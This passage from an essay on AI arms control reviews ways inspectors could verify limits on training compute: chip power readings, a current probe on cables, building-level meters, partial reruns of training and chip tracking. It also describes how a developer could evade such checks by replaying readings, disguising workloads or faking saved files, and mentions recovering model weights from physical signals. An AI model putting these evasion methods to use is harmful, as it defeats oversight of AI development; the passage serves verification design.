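
Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. They are right about rules on what a model may do, since no instrument can measure whether a model will deceive its users. Their argument applies less to limits on computation, because large training runs need thousands of chips for months, and outsiders can measure the power those chips draw.

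Rahman and Tajdari recorded the chips' own readings during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, and their software used them to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent. In the basic test, the software mistook about 3 percent of other jobs for training. The method assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the readings. For 49 workloads, the researchers compared the power reading with that of an ordinary smart plug, the kind of independent check an inspector would want.

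Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an owner could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and identified training with 97 percent accuracy, without data from the chip. An owner cannot fake this signal just by editing a file. But the experiment covered only one chip, and an inspector would need access to the building and probably a continuing presence there.

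The probe can also reveal more than inspectors need. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights. The probe took ten million readings a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that it worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. An agreement could therefore require a much slower instrument, which should still give inspectors what they need while limiting what else they can learn.

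An even slower meter may be enough to detect training in a whole building. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with 1 percent false alarms. The most effective disguise they tried still failed at least 87 percent of the time over a full day. In small-scale training, it also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. These findings come from simulated power data, however, and other machines with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms.

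Detecting training is also easier than measuring it. To check the limit, an inspector would have to estimate the number of operations from electricity use, and the conversion depends on the chips, the software and the kind of calculation. For the run of 7.2×10^25 operations, an estimate that might be up to 28 percent too low would still show compliance. For a run of 9.5×10^25, the error could be no more than about 5 percent, the same margin that caused so much trouble in SALT II.

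Unlike missile analysts, who could not repeat a flight test, AI inspectors could repeat part of a training run. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which trusted computers rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and compare the results with the developer's saved files. Repeating 1 percent of the run in their example would take about 18 days on 1,000 similar chips. Because the match may be only approximate and a developer might be able to fake saved files that pass, Baker and colleagues recommend further tests. The check also requires the weights and training data, which the developer would probably release only inside a jointly guarded center.

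Even a successful rerun would confirm only the run that the developer had declared. The Soviet Union could not hide an ICBM launch, but a training run takes place indoors, and a developer could withhold its entire log. Inspectors would therefore have to know where the chips were. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement would first have to specify which types of chips to track, and leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips could also be used to break the rules.
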